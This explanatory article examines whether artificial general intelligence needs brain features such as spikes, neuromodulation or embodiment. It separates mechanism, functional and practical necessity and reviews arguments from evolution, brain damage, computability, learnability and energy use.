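# Does General Intelligence Require Specific Biological Features?

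## What does it mean to say that general intelligence needs a biological feature?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do the full range of cognitive work people can do. The only examples of general intelligence that everyone accepts are living creatures, and many neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers conclude that a machine must share some feature of the brain or body to qualify as AGI. This is a necessity claim, meaning that no system can be generally intelligent without the feature. The five features that come up most often are spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal; neuromodulation, in which chemical signals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond; continual plasticity, in which connections keep changing throughout life; embodiment, or having a body that senses and acts; and recurrence, or processing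 that feeds back into itself.

A mathematical result from late 2026 shows what is in dispute. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, a space of infinitely long lists of numbers in which lengths and angles make sense) maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On December 2, the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its language model Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace, proving that the answer is no. An internal research version of Claude found the proof on November 14, nine days after taking in a related construction from OpenAI, according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The checking project Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-verified version, and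 *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the formal statement matches the original question.

Claude has no spiking neurons and no body. Language models also ordinarily run with fixed weights, the numbers set during training, so the OpenAI construction presumably reached the proof as text in the model's input and left no lasting change inside it. Yet many researchers deny that such systems are generally intelligent, some of them on biological grounds. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a workshop on neuroscience and AI, hypothesise that a body is necessary. Other objections are not biological. After a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that AGI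 would not have needed a human to guide the work.

### Three grades of necessity

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. Oxygen is necessary for a wood fire but not sufficient, since a log can sit in fresh air for years without burning. People easily confuse the two when discussing the brain. Human beings show that all five features, together with a great deal else, are sufficient for general intelligence, but not that any one of these is necessary. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes this a formal test, under which a candidate requirement counts only if any general intelligence would need it, not merely because humans have it.

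"Necessary" can have three strengths. Flight is a useful example because nobody has much at stake in what flight requires. The National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* explains that a bird's wing provides both lift, from air moving over its curved surface, and propulsion, from flapping.

A claim of mechanism necessity holds that a capacity requires the same mechanism that biology uses, as in the claim that nothing can fly without flapping. Aeroplanes refute that example, because they get lift from a rigid wing and thrust from an engine. Flapping does work in machines (the German engineering company Festo built a robot gull in 2011 that takes off, flies and lands by beating its wings), but it is one of several ways to fly.

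Suppose the claim is instead that nothing can stay up without an upward force equal to its weight. This is a claim of functional necessity, meaning that a certain function is required but any mechanism that performs it will do. The claim is true and follows from Newton's laws. Rigid wings, helicopter rotors and rocket exhaust can all provide this force, so each is a functional equivalent of the bird's wing as a source of upward force. But if "upward force" is replaced with "lift from air flowing over a wing", a hot-air balloon becomes a counterexample, because the narrower wording specifies a mechanism as well as a function. The same mistake is common in arguments about brains.

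Practical necessity is the weakest grade. A feature is necessary in this sense if general intelligence is possible in principle without it but would take too much energy, data or time. A rocket can hover without wings if its engines' thrust equals its weight. An airliner in level flight needs thrust of less than a tenth of its weight because its wings turn forward motion into lift. Crossing the Atlantic without wings is physically possible, but no airline could afford the fuel. Claims of practical necessity depend on prices and engineering, so they can be true in one decade and false in the next, unlike claims that follow from Newton's laws.

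The same three readings apply to each biological feature. For example, someone who says that intelligence needs spikes may mean that only electrical pulses in cells (or close copies of them) can produce it. They may mean that it needs something spikes provide, such as precisely timed signals, which a chip could provide in another way. Or they may mean that a machine without spikes would use too much electricity. Evidence for the claim about electricity does not support the claim about pulses.

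Some published arguments make clear which grade of necessity they claim. Kyambadde's philosophy thesis, *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models* (2023), argues for functional necessity. It grants that felt experience in its human form may depend on the brain's biochemistry, but argues that AGI needs the roles felt experience plays, which a computational model could reproduce. Ma and Narayanan take the same kind of position on bodies in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026). They argue that intelligence requires grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. A body provides that link, but something else might too, so it doesn't follow that intelligence requires a body.

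### How neurons and language models work

A neuron is a cell with a voltage across its outer membrane. Other neurons raise or lower that voltage through synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to the next. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, which lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the cell's output fibre. At the synapses on the far end, the spike triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with activity. Neuroscientists regard these changes as the main way brains store what they learn.

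An artificial neural network uses a very simplified version of this. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which correspond to synaptic strengths, then adds up the results and applies a simple function f to the sum. Its output is the number f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) rather than a pulse.

Current language models use a network design called the transformer. Software cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with the tokens before it and mixes information from the relevant ones into the token's own list. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the list for "it" can draw heavily on the list for "trophy". A block of artificial neurons then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network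 gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training sets the weights. The network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually add a further stage that rewards good answers. After release, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Fellous and colleagues describe this as two time scales, a long and expensive pretraining and a fast phase of use, whereas biological learning runs over many scales, from seconds to a lifetime.

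Anything new must therefore reach the model through its context, the text or other input it can use while answering. The context includes the user's request, any documents supplied with it, and the model's own output so far. If someone adds a new proof technique to the context, the model can apply it, but once that text is removed, the model is exactly as it was before.

A spiking neuron is silent most of the time and communicates through the number and timing of its pulses, while Fellous and colleagues note that language models rely on dense matrix multiplications, in which nearly every unit takes part in every step. In neuromodulation, small groups of cells release dopamine, serotonin or noradrenaline over wide areas, which alters how strongly the neurons there respond and how readily their synapses change. A standard language model has no separate broadcast signal of this kind. Continual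 plasticity means that a system's connections undergo lasting changes throughout its working life, which fixed weights rule out.

Embodiment means having a body that senses an environment and acts on it, so that each action changes what the system senses next. Fellous and colleagues count simulated bodies as well as physical ones. A system is recurrent if its output or internal state becomes input to a later step. Signals in the brain's cortex run backwards as well as forwards between areas. Each pass through a transformer runs only from the first layer to the last, but every token the model produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, so whether language models lack recurrence depends on how strictly one defines it.

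### Levels of analysis and multiple realizability

The neuroscientist David Marr gave cognitive science its usual vocabulary for separating a function from the machinery behind it. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976) distinguished four levels at which one can describe a nervous system, and Marr's 1982 book *Vision* reduced them to three. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr used a cash register as an example. Its computation is addition, its algorithm might use Arabic numerals and carry the one, and its physical parts might represent digits as positions on a metal wheel or charges in a circuit.

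*Computational Psychology* works through a biological example, the barn owl, level by level. The owl's problem is to locate a mouse in the dark from the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. Its procedure is to delay one ear's signal by various amounts and detect which delay makes the two signals coincide. Neurons carry out this procedure, acting as delay lines and coincidence detectors. Two microphones and a computer can solve the same problem, and even use the same procedure, without neurons.

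Marr thought that the lowest level could not explain the rest. He wrote in *Vision*, in a passage reproduced in the University of Basel's *BLUEPRINTS OF THE MIND*, that studying perception through neurons alone is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Marr and Poggio add that the problem determines the computation, but the mechanisms depend on the available hardware. Evolution had cells to work with, so we should expect a brain and a data centre to use different mechanisms even if both solve the same problem.

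Mechanism necessity is a claim about Marr's implementational level. Functional necessity is a claim about one of the two levels above it, the computational or the algorithmic. For example, "a general intelligence must retain what it learns" is a computational claim, while "it must retain it by replaying the day's events during rest" is an algorithmic claim and much easier to refute. Practical necessity is a comparison of the resources that different implementations need.

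Philosophers call the underlying idea multiple realizability, meaning that the same higher-level kind can exist in physically different forms. Bakshi traces it to Jerry Fodor's 1974 work on why sciences such as economics do not reduce to physics. Bakshi's levels are those of different sciences, not Marr's. Comparing bird and mammal brains provides a modest test of the idea. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a layered sheet, and birds do much of theirs with regions built on a different plan. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* reports that the two structures enlarged independently after the lineages split about 350 million years ago, and that birds and mammals perform many of the same mental tasks. So complex cognition does not need a mammalian cortex. The comparison cannot show whether it needs spikes or neuromodulators, because birds and mammals both have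 them.

Evidence that intelligence needs a multiply realizable function is not evidence that it needs the brain's way of performing that function. Writers often overlook this distinction. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* sets the goal of synthetic brains that match the adaptive behaviour of biological ones, and says that this entails giving them the same special-purpose computing machinery. That may be right if "machinery" means what the circuits compute, but it doesn't follow if the word means the circuits themselves. Multiple realizability means only that other implementations are possible for functions of a certain kind. Someone still has to find one, and for a particular function there may be no alternative that anyone can build or afford.

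### Three definitions of general intelligence

Whether a feature is necessary also depends on the definition of general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from some twenty years ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The same system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Three families of definitions matter most for biological arguments.

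The narrowest definitions of general intelligence cover cognitive work, the kind a person could do remotely through a computer. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an influential one in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that, under their definition, physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite. Wider definitions cover all human work, including physical work. One that is common in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists as high-level machine intelligence, requires a system to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Read strictly, this includes the work of cooks, nurses and electricians. A third group of definitions starts from animals. Fellous and colleagues broadly describe intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn,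 survive and reproduce in a changing environment.

Whether general intelligence needs a body depends on the definition of general intelligence. Under the organism definition, it does, at least if simulated bodies count, because something that cannot sense and act cannot survive in an environment. This is true by definition, so no experiment could overturn it. A model could settle the invariant subspace problem and still fail this standard, while an octopus may pass it. Under the definition that covers all human work, the system must be able to move things in the physical world, but it could do so with a rented robot arm. Whether it needed a body in order to learn remains open. Under the definition confined to cognitive work, the whole question is open, and only evidence can decide it.

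The definitions also differ on whether general intelligence requires learning. The organism definition requires it, as does any definition of AGI under which a system must learn new work as well as do it. None of them specifies where the learning must be stored. The claim that it must be stored as lasting changes in the system's connections goes further, and would be false if a long enough context, or notes the system can consult, worked as well. None of the three definitions mentions spikes, neuromodulators or recurrence, so the case for needing them has to rest entirely on evidence.

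A definition can also turn a practical requirement into a strict one. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information". On this definition, a feature that merely saves time or data cannot be necessary. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, which makes saving data part of being intelligent. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, leans the same way. Musser interviewed him in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and Bach's view is that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Bach and Agüera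 y Arcas could agree on how current models work and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

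## Why think that a feature of the brain is required, and how could the claim be tested?

Settling on a definition of AGI still leaves the question of evidence. Researchers who argue that general intelligence requires some biological feature, call it F, usually start from one of four premises:

1. Every known general intelligence has F.
2. Evolution conserved F over a very long time, or produced it repeatedly in separate lineages.
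3. Removing F from a brain destroys an ability that general intelligence needs.
4. Current AI systems lack F, and they also lack some ability that people have.

Each of these arguments needs a further premise to show that general intelligence requires F. Writers often leave that premise out, and it is usually the weakest.

### From brains to all possible minds

Reasoning from the known cases assumes that they are a fair sample of the possible ones. Humans are the only undisputed case. A more generous list might add apes, crows and octopuses, but the last common ancestor of these animals, more than 500 million years ago, probably already had spiking neurons. If so, crows and octopuses inherited their spikes, and counting them separately adds little. All of these animals also have DNA and mitochondria, which hardly anyone thinks general intelligence requires. The known cases give an engineer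 a reason to try F, but not to rule out alternatives.

Repeated evolution seems to be better evidence because lineages that reach the same solution separately did not inherit it, but they may have faced the same limits. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and all four groups flapped their wings. A naturalist in 1800 could have concluded that flight requires flapping, but a better explanation is that animals move by muscle, which can only pull and relax, and have never evolved propellers.

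Conservation is even weaker evidence, since a feature can persist merely because it is hard to change. In mammals, one of the nerves to the larynx runs down into the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. In a giraffe this detour makes the nerve several metres long, although the larynx is close to the brain.

Brains evolved under tight limits on energy, wiring and genetic information. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) cites estimates that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy and runs on about 17 watts. Every long nerve fibre takes up room in the skull, burns energy and delays the signal it carries. The genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, for the entire body, while the brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses. Genes cannot specify each connection, so they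 encode rules for growing a brain, and experience must determine the remaining details of the wiring.

Some features of the brain may solve problems that machines do not have, such as a tight limit on energy or the inability to copy learned knowledge directly to offspring. A data centre can draw megawatts, and engineers can copy a trained network's weights exactly from one machine to another. Repeated evolution of a feature is good evidence that animals need it in practice, but it is evidence about machines only to the extent that they face the same limits.

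The argument from brain damage assumes that every intelligent system needs whatever a human brain needs. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could form almost no new memories of events. So a human brain needs the hippocampus to store events, but a laptop can store them without one.

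Damage in adulthood can make a part of the brain seem more necessary than it is. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and an adult who suddenly loses it is severely disabled. Yet a few people born without one walk, talk and live fairly independently, presumably because the rest of the brain compensated as it developed.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025) gives a careful version of the argument from what AI lacks. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* concludes, partly from the high cost of retraining language models, that AI needs further inspiration from biology to cope with the physical world. In one of the paper's examples, a driver hears an odd rumble from the front right wheel and later asks a language model about it, which can discuss the rumble but could not have noticed it.

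That model lacks spikes, neuromodulators and a body, but it also lacks a microphone near the wheel. A system can lack both a biological feature and an ability without the first causing the second. We can find the cause by adding one missing thing at a time, starting with the microphone. The argument that AI lacks an ability because it lacks a biological feature also fails if AI gains the ability without the feature. For example, anyone who had argued that AI couldn't do original research mathematics because it lacks spikes would have had to drop that claim by late 2026, when Claude settled the invariant subspace problem.

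### What artificial networks can compute in principle

Two kinds of mathematical result make it hard to defend a necessity claim by arguing that networks of simple artificial units, however large, cannot produce what brains produce.

Universal approximation theorems are about functions, which are rules that assign an output to every input. They show that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs and any positive tolerance ε, some network F with a single layer of units between input and output satisfies |F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the range.

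The case of a single input shows why. A unit with a steep S-shaped response acts like a switch that turns on when the input passes some point a. Subtracting a second unit that turns on at a later point b leaves a bump between a and b. The sum of enough narrow bumps of the right heights can closely approximate any continuous curve.

A Turing-complete system can carry out any procedure that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of step-by-step computation, can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that recurrent neural networks are Turing-complete, and Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved the same for transformers in 2019. Both proofs rely on idealisations that no physical machine satisfies, such as numbers of unlimited precision, and both let the network run for as many steps as it needs. A single pass through a network of fixed depth can do much less, which matters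 for claims about recurrence.

If thinking is a kind of computation, these results undercut mechanism necessity for any ability that consists in producing the right outputs. Some people reject that premise, including the physicist Roger Penrose, who has argued that human thought goes beyond anything a Turing machine can do. Even if the premise is true, the theorems leave two practical questions open.

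One limitation is the size of the network. A network that covers its inputs with bumps, ten along each dimension, needs 10 bumps for one input, 100 for two, and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Useful functions usually have structure that allows a far smaller network, but the theorem does not guarantee that a smaller one will be enough.

The other is learning. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them from limited examples, and it may fail. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, too slow to compute, unlearnable from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the network can represent, or not a computation at all. A surprising number are about learnability. Guerzhoy includes Yann LeCun's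 argument that AI needs an internal model of the world among these, since a large enough network could represent such a model and the dispute is about whether it can learn one from text.

Many biological arguments become clearer when we separate which functions a network can represent from how much experience it needs to learn them. For example, it is implausible that a machine needs neuromodulation to represent the right functions, but it might need more experience to learn them without it, and that is worth testing experimentally.

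### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

The most ambitious theoretical claim about learning is that no method could learn human-like behaviour from examples in a reasonable time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. Ingenia has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future.

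The formal version encodes each situation s as a string of n bits and lets Bₛ be the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the score from guessing at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above it, which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia need not succeed every time, either. A small but non-negligible chance of finding such a program is enough. The argument then runs as follows:

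1. Human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists.
2. A problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.
3. A fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
4. So no fast method for Ingenia's task exists.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives sample bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. The solver is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is hard, given a standard assumption in complexity theory.

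If Ingenia had a fast method, we could use it to decide quickly whether a perfect program exists for the labelled strings. We would give it the strings as though they were situations and human behaviours, run it several times, and check the resulting programs on fresh samples. A perfect program must exist if the best of these beats a coin toss, and none exists if they all fail to. But this problem is hard, so solving it quickly would be a contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests.

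Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 3. The samples in Ingenia's task come from human behaviour, while those in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those other sources, and so fail to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The appendix to van Rooij and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by requiring the method to work whatever the source, but that changes the task. The proof then shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

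Guerzhoy shows that if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same proof makes image recognition on ImageNet intractable. Yet neural networks succeeded at it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. It goes wrong because it doesn't account for the many regularities in human behaviour and photographs, such as chess moves obeying the rules of chess, or for learning methods with built-in tendencies that suit them.

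One could try to repair the argument by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour might contain every hard pattern after all. Guerzhoy answers that a record of the intermediate steps could make such patterns much easier to learn, and that nobody has shown that people actually carry out arbitrary procedures. These replies do not prove that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim they do.

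Guerzhoy's 2026 taxonomy includes a later reply to the broader claim that creating human-level minds is intractable by any route. Physical processes on Earth created such minds, so if the task is intractable, either complexity theorists are wrong about which problems are hard or humanity is the product of astronomical luck. This reply is weaker against the narrower theorem, because evolution did not work by imitating samples of human behaviour.

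Even if its proof were sound, the theorem would not support the claim that general intelligence requires a particular biological feature. Ingenia may use any method, so the proof would also rule out a robot with spiking neurons and artificial dopamine. The theorem also concerns imitating humans, whereas AGI defined by cognitive work requires competence. For example, a correct mathematical proof that no human had found would count as cognitive work even if the system that produced it were very unlike a human.

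### Chirimuuta on biological detail

Chirimuuta's 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted* disputes a different assumption, that engineers can separate what matters for intelligence from the cells that carry it out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces this simplification to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, a summary of part of the book, Chirimuuta accepts that such models are useful but argues that it is a mistake to confuse a model with the thing it represents and forget what the model leaves out. The philosopher A. N. Whitehead named this mistake the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. Computers have a clean division between software and hardware because engineers designed them that way, but research on neurons has found no such division between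 the cognitive and the merely biological properties of brain tissue.

The book applies this mainly to consciousness. The 2026 paper extends it to AGI through the idea of practical medium independence. A system has this property if engineers could feasibly implement some formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, and that description accounts for everything the system is known to do. Ordinary artificial networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out the brain's chemistry. A molecule-by-molecule simulation might meet the second, but would take far too much computation to run at the scale of a brain.

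Chirimuuta thinks that brains lack practical medium independence because such independence wastes resources. Suppose two people signal to each other with an arm that is either up or down, so that each position conveys one bit. If they also use the angle of the arm, they can convey much more, though with a greater risk of misreading. But a code based on angles is harder to transfer to a flag or a candle. A code conveys the most for the least energy when it exploits the peculiarities of its material, but this ties it to that material. Brains evolved under pressure to economise, so they probably exploit the peculiarities of living cells. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible, and that synthetic biology may be the only feasible route. This argument leaves open whether being alive is itself required.

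This is a strong argument that copying a brain would take a lot of resources, but a much weaker argument about AGI. Chirimuuta's "human-like AGI" includes consciousness and understanding, and has to work by approximating the brain's algorithms. She allows that digital networks may already have an alien kind of intelligence. A system that does the same cognitive work in a different way need not reproduce the brain's chemistry.

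It is also unclear how much of the chemistry matters even to a brain. Chirimuuta cites a 2018 simulation by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues in which a drastically simplified model of visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, a commentary on her book, raises the complaint that she never explains how biology makes the difference.

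The energy comparison is also less lopsided than it looks. Chirimuuta quotes figures of 17 watts for a brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, but a cluster can serve many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp instead compares energy per token, a unit of text. People talk at 100 to 300 words a minute, or about two tokens a word, so a 20-watt brain uses roughly 2 to 6 joules per token. Language models on an ordinary data-centre chip used a similar amount or less, though they only had to match GPT-2, a weak system from 2019, and the figure leaves out training energy. By Olin-Ammentorp's other estimate, energy per synaptic operation, the brain is still more efficient than most AI chips, sometimes by a factor of thousands or more.

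Chirimuuta acknowledges that nobody has worked out how much computing it would take to simulate a circuit's chemical and electrical signalling. Without that figure, she notes, one cannot tell whether the barrier is today's power supply or something no technology could overcome.

### Four tests

Better evidence for a necessity claim can come from four kinds of test, and each bears on a different grade of necessity.

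One way to test the claim in brains is ablation, which means removing a part to see what is lost. Neuroscientists can now silence chosen cells in an animal for a few seconds and then restore them, which avoids much of the confusion that permanent damage causes. If an ability survives without the feature, that ability does not require the feature, even in brains. If the ability disappears, the feature performs some function for it in that brain, and the next step is to look for something else that could perform that function.

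In machine ablation, engineers train the same system twice from scratch, once with F and once without, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. The comparison is fair only if both versions get the same data and computing power, and if the engineers tune the version without F as carefully as the other. The result shows how much more the system needs without F, such as ten times as many examples. Machine ablation is therefore the natural test of practical necessity, although a result from a small system may not hold in a large one.

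One generally intelligent machine without spikes would refute the claim that intelligence requires them, just as the aeroplane refuted the claim that flight requires flapping. The failure to build such a machine so far is much weaker evidence that spikes are required, since nobody had built an aeroplane by 1900 either. It is hard to show that a machine really is generally intelligent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed by Quanta Magazine in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), thinks that researchers lack good ways of measuring machine cognition. The interview mentions a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse, Clever Hans, was reading its questioners' body language. The machine must also lack spikes and anything that does the same job. If it contains a functional equivalent, it refutes the claim that intelligence requires spikes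 themselves (mechanism necessity) but not the claim that it requires what spikes do (functional necessity).

A proof that systems without F cannot compute something general intelligence requires would establish that F is necessary more firmly than any experiment could. Such proofs exist for simple systems. Guerzhoy points out that an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot add two arbitrary integers. If the numbers are long enough, the digits it needs lie outside its window. This proof does not apply to a language model that can see both numbers and write out the carrying step by step. A proof about real AI systems would have to describe them as they run, including their context and written notes, and concern a task that people can do.

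## Does general intelligence need neurons that spike?

Spikes are the easiest of the five features to test by machine ablation, because engineers can build nearly the same network with and without them. People who think general intelligence needs spikes usually argue either that a spiking neuron computes something an ordinary artificial unit cannot, or that spikes let the brain run on only about 20 watts.

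### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard simple model of a spiking cell keeps track of one number, the voltage V. Input pushes V up, and V drains away by itself, like water in a leaking bucket:

τ dV/dt = −V + I

Here I is the input, expressed as the voltage the cell would settle at if it never fired, and the time constant τ sets how fast the voltage leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops back to zero. If the input is constant and V starts at zero, the solution is V(t) = I(1 − e^(−t/τ)). With a threshold of 1, the time between spikes is therefore

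T = τ ln(I / (I − 1)).

If τ is 20 milliseconds, an input of 1.5 gives T = 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 46 times a second. An input of 2 gives T = 20 × ln 2, or about 14 milliseconds, so it fires about 72 times a second. If the input is 1 or less, the voltage never reaches the threshold and the neuron never fires.

So the neuron's firing rate is zero up to an input of 1, then climbs and soon follows a nearly straight line. The most common artificial unit has almost the same graph: it outputs zero if the weighted sum of its inputs is negative and the sum itself if it is positive. Under steady input, a spiking neuron's rate carries roughly the same information as an artificial unit's output.

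Reading a firing rate takes time, though. In the first 100 milliseconds, the neuron fires four times on an input of 1.5 and seven times on an input of 2, whereas an artificial unit outputs its number in one step. The first spike comes after 22 milliseconds on an input of 1.5 and after 14 on an input of 2, so a receiver that can measure time from the start of the input can tell the two apart from a single spike.

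### What precise timing can add

In 1997 the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass proved that using the timing of spikes can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed for a task. One such task is to decide whether any two numbers in a list of n are equal, where either answer is acceptable if no two are equal but some are very close. If each number sets the arrival time of one spike, a single neuron can solve the task, provided its threshold is too high for one spike to reach but low enough for two that arrive almost together. He proved that a network of ordinary units with smooth S-shaped responses needs at least about n/2 hidden units, or about 5,000 for a list of 10,000 numbers. He also showed that small spiking networks can compute whatever small networks of ordinary units can.

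The theorem shows that spiking networks can be smaller than ordinary ones for one kind of task. A larger ordinary network can still solve the problem, and so can a computer that sorts the list and compares neighbouring entries. The size advantage also depends on spikes arriving at precise times, and real neurons are noisy.

Animals use precise timing in hearing and touch. People can detect a difference of about ten microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other, roughly a hundredth of the length of a spike. In 2004 Roland Johansson and Ingvars Birznieks recorded from nerve fibres in human fingertips and found that the order in which the fibres first fired indicated the direction of a force and the shape of the surface sooner than firing rates could. But microphones and a computer can also measure tiny differences in a sound's arrival time, as with the barn owl's problem.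 A digital recording holds about 48,000 samples a second from each microphone, and software can recover delays even shorter than the gap between samples.

It is less clear that thinking uses spike timing at all. In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) proposes building AGI from sparse binary codes, modelled on the brain, that represent information by which neurons fire together. Overmann wants AGI to work much as the brain does, but expects precise timing to matter mainly in sensation and movement, and doubts that it is fundamental to memory or symbolic thought. The proposal comes from one researcher, and its claims about how the cortex works are conjecture.

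### How much one neuron computes

The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a single point. Real neurons collect their inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that also do some processing. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate one such cell. They took a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, fed random spikes into its synapses, and trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the cell closely, while one hidden layer was enough to match a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

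Most of the difference came from one type of channel, the NMDA receptor. It passes much current only when a chemical signal arrives and the local voltage is already high. Neighbouring synapses therefore produce more current when active together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Each stretch of dendrite acts somewhat like a small unit with its own threshold, and the cell body combines the results. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell.

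This is good evidence that dendrites make a cortical neuron much more complex than an artificial unit, and it raises some estimates of how much computing the brain does, but it is poor evidence that intelligence needs such neurons. The networks had to reproduce the cell's response to random input, including details that the brain may never use. A network that predicted every ripple in a basin of water would also have to be large, but that wouldn't show that the basin was solving a hard problem. Five to eight layers were enough with the training method used, but they aren't a proven minimum. The networks were also ordinary artificial ones, so their success suggests that enough simple units can stand in for a complicated cell, which counts against mechanism necessity.

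Spiking networks do need some nonlinearity of this kind. Thalmeier, Uhlmann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Universal Computations with Spikes*, worked out how to make networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons do general-purpose computing. In the simpler of their two designs, each neuron n carries a continuous signal

xₙ = Vₙ + θrₙ,

where Vₙ is its voltage, rₙ is a smoothed version of its spike train, and θ is the size of the voltage drop after a spike. When the neuron fires, Vₙ falls by θ and rₙ jumps by 1, so the two changes cancel and xₙ stays smooth. If the synapses or dendrites saturate, meaning that extra input has less and less effect, the signals obey nearly the same equations as a standard network without spikes. The saturation does the job of the function f in an ordinary artificial unit.

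With between tens and a few thousand neurons, these spiking networks learned to generate chaotic patterns, solve tasks that require memory, and model an external system well enough to control it. This answered the doubts of some neuroscience researchers about whether noisy, discontinuous spiking could support such computation. Thalmeier and colleagues report that the tasks were as complicated as those that non-spiking networks of similar size learn, so the spiking networks matched ordinary ones on these tasks but did not outperform them.

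### The energy argument

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, base their case on energy use. The human brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer, and most neurons in the areas for learning and decision-making are silent at any given moment. They also cite a calculation that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That calculation draws on a project to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, so, like Chirimuuta's argument, it is much more relevant to the resources needed to copy a brain than to those needed for AGI.

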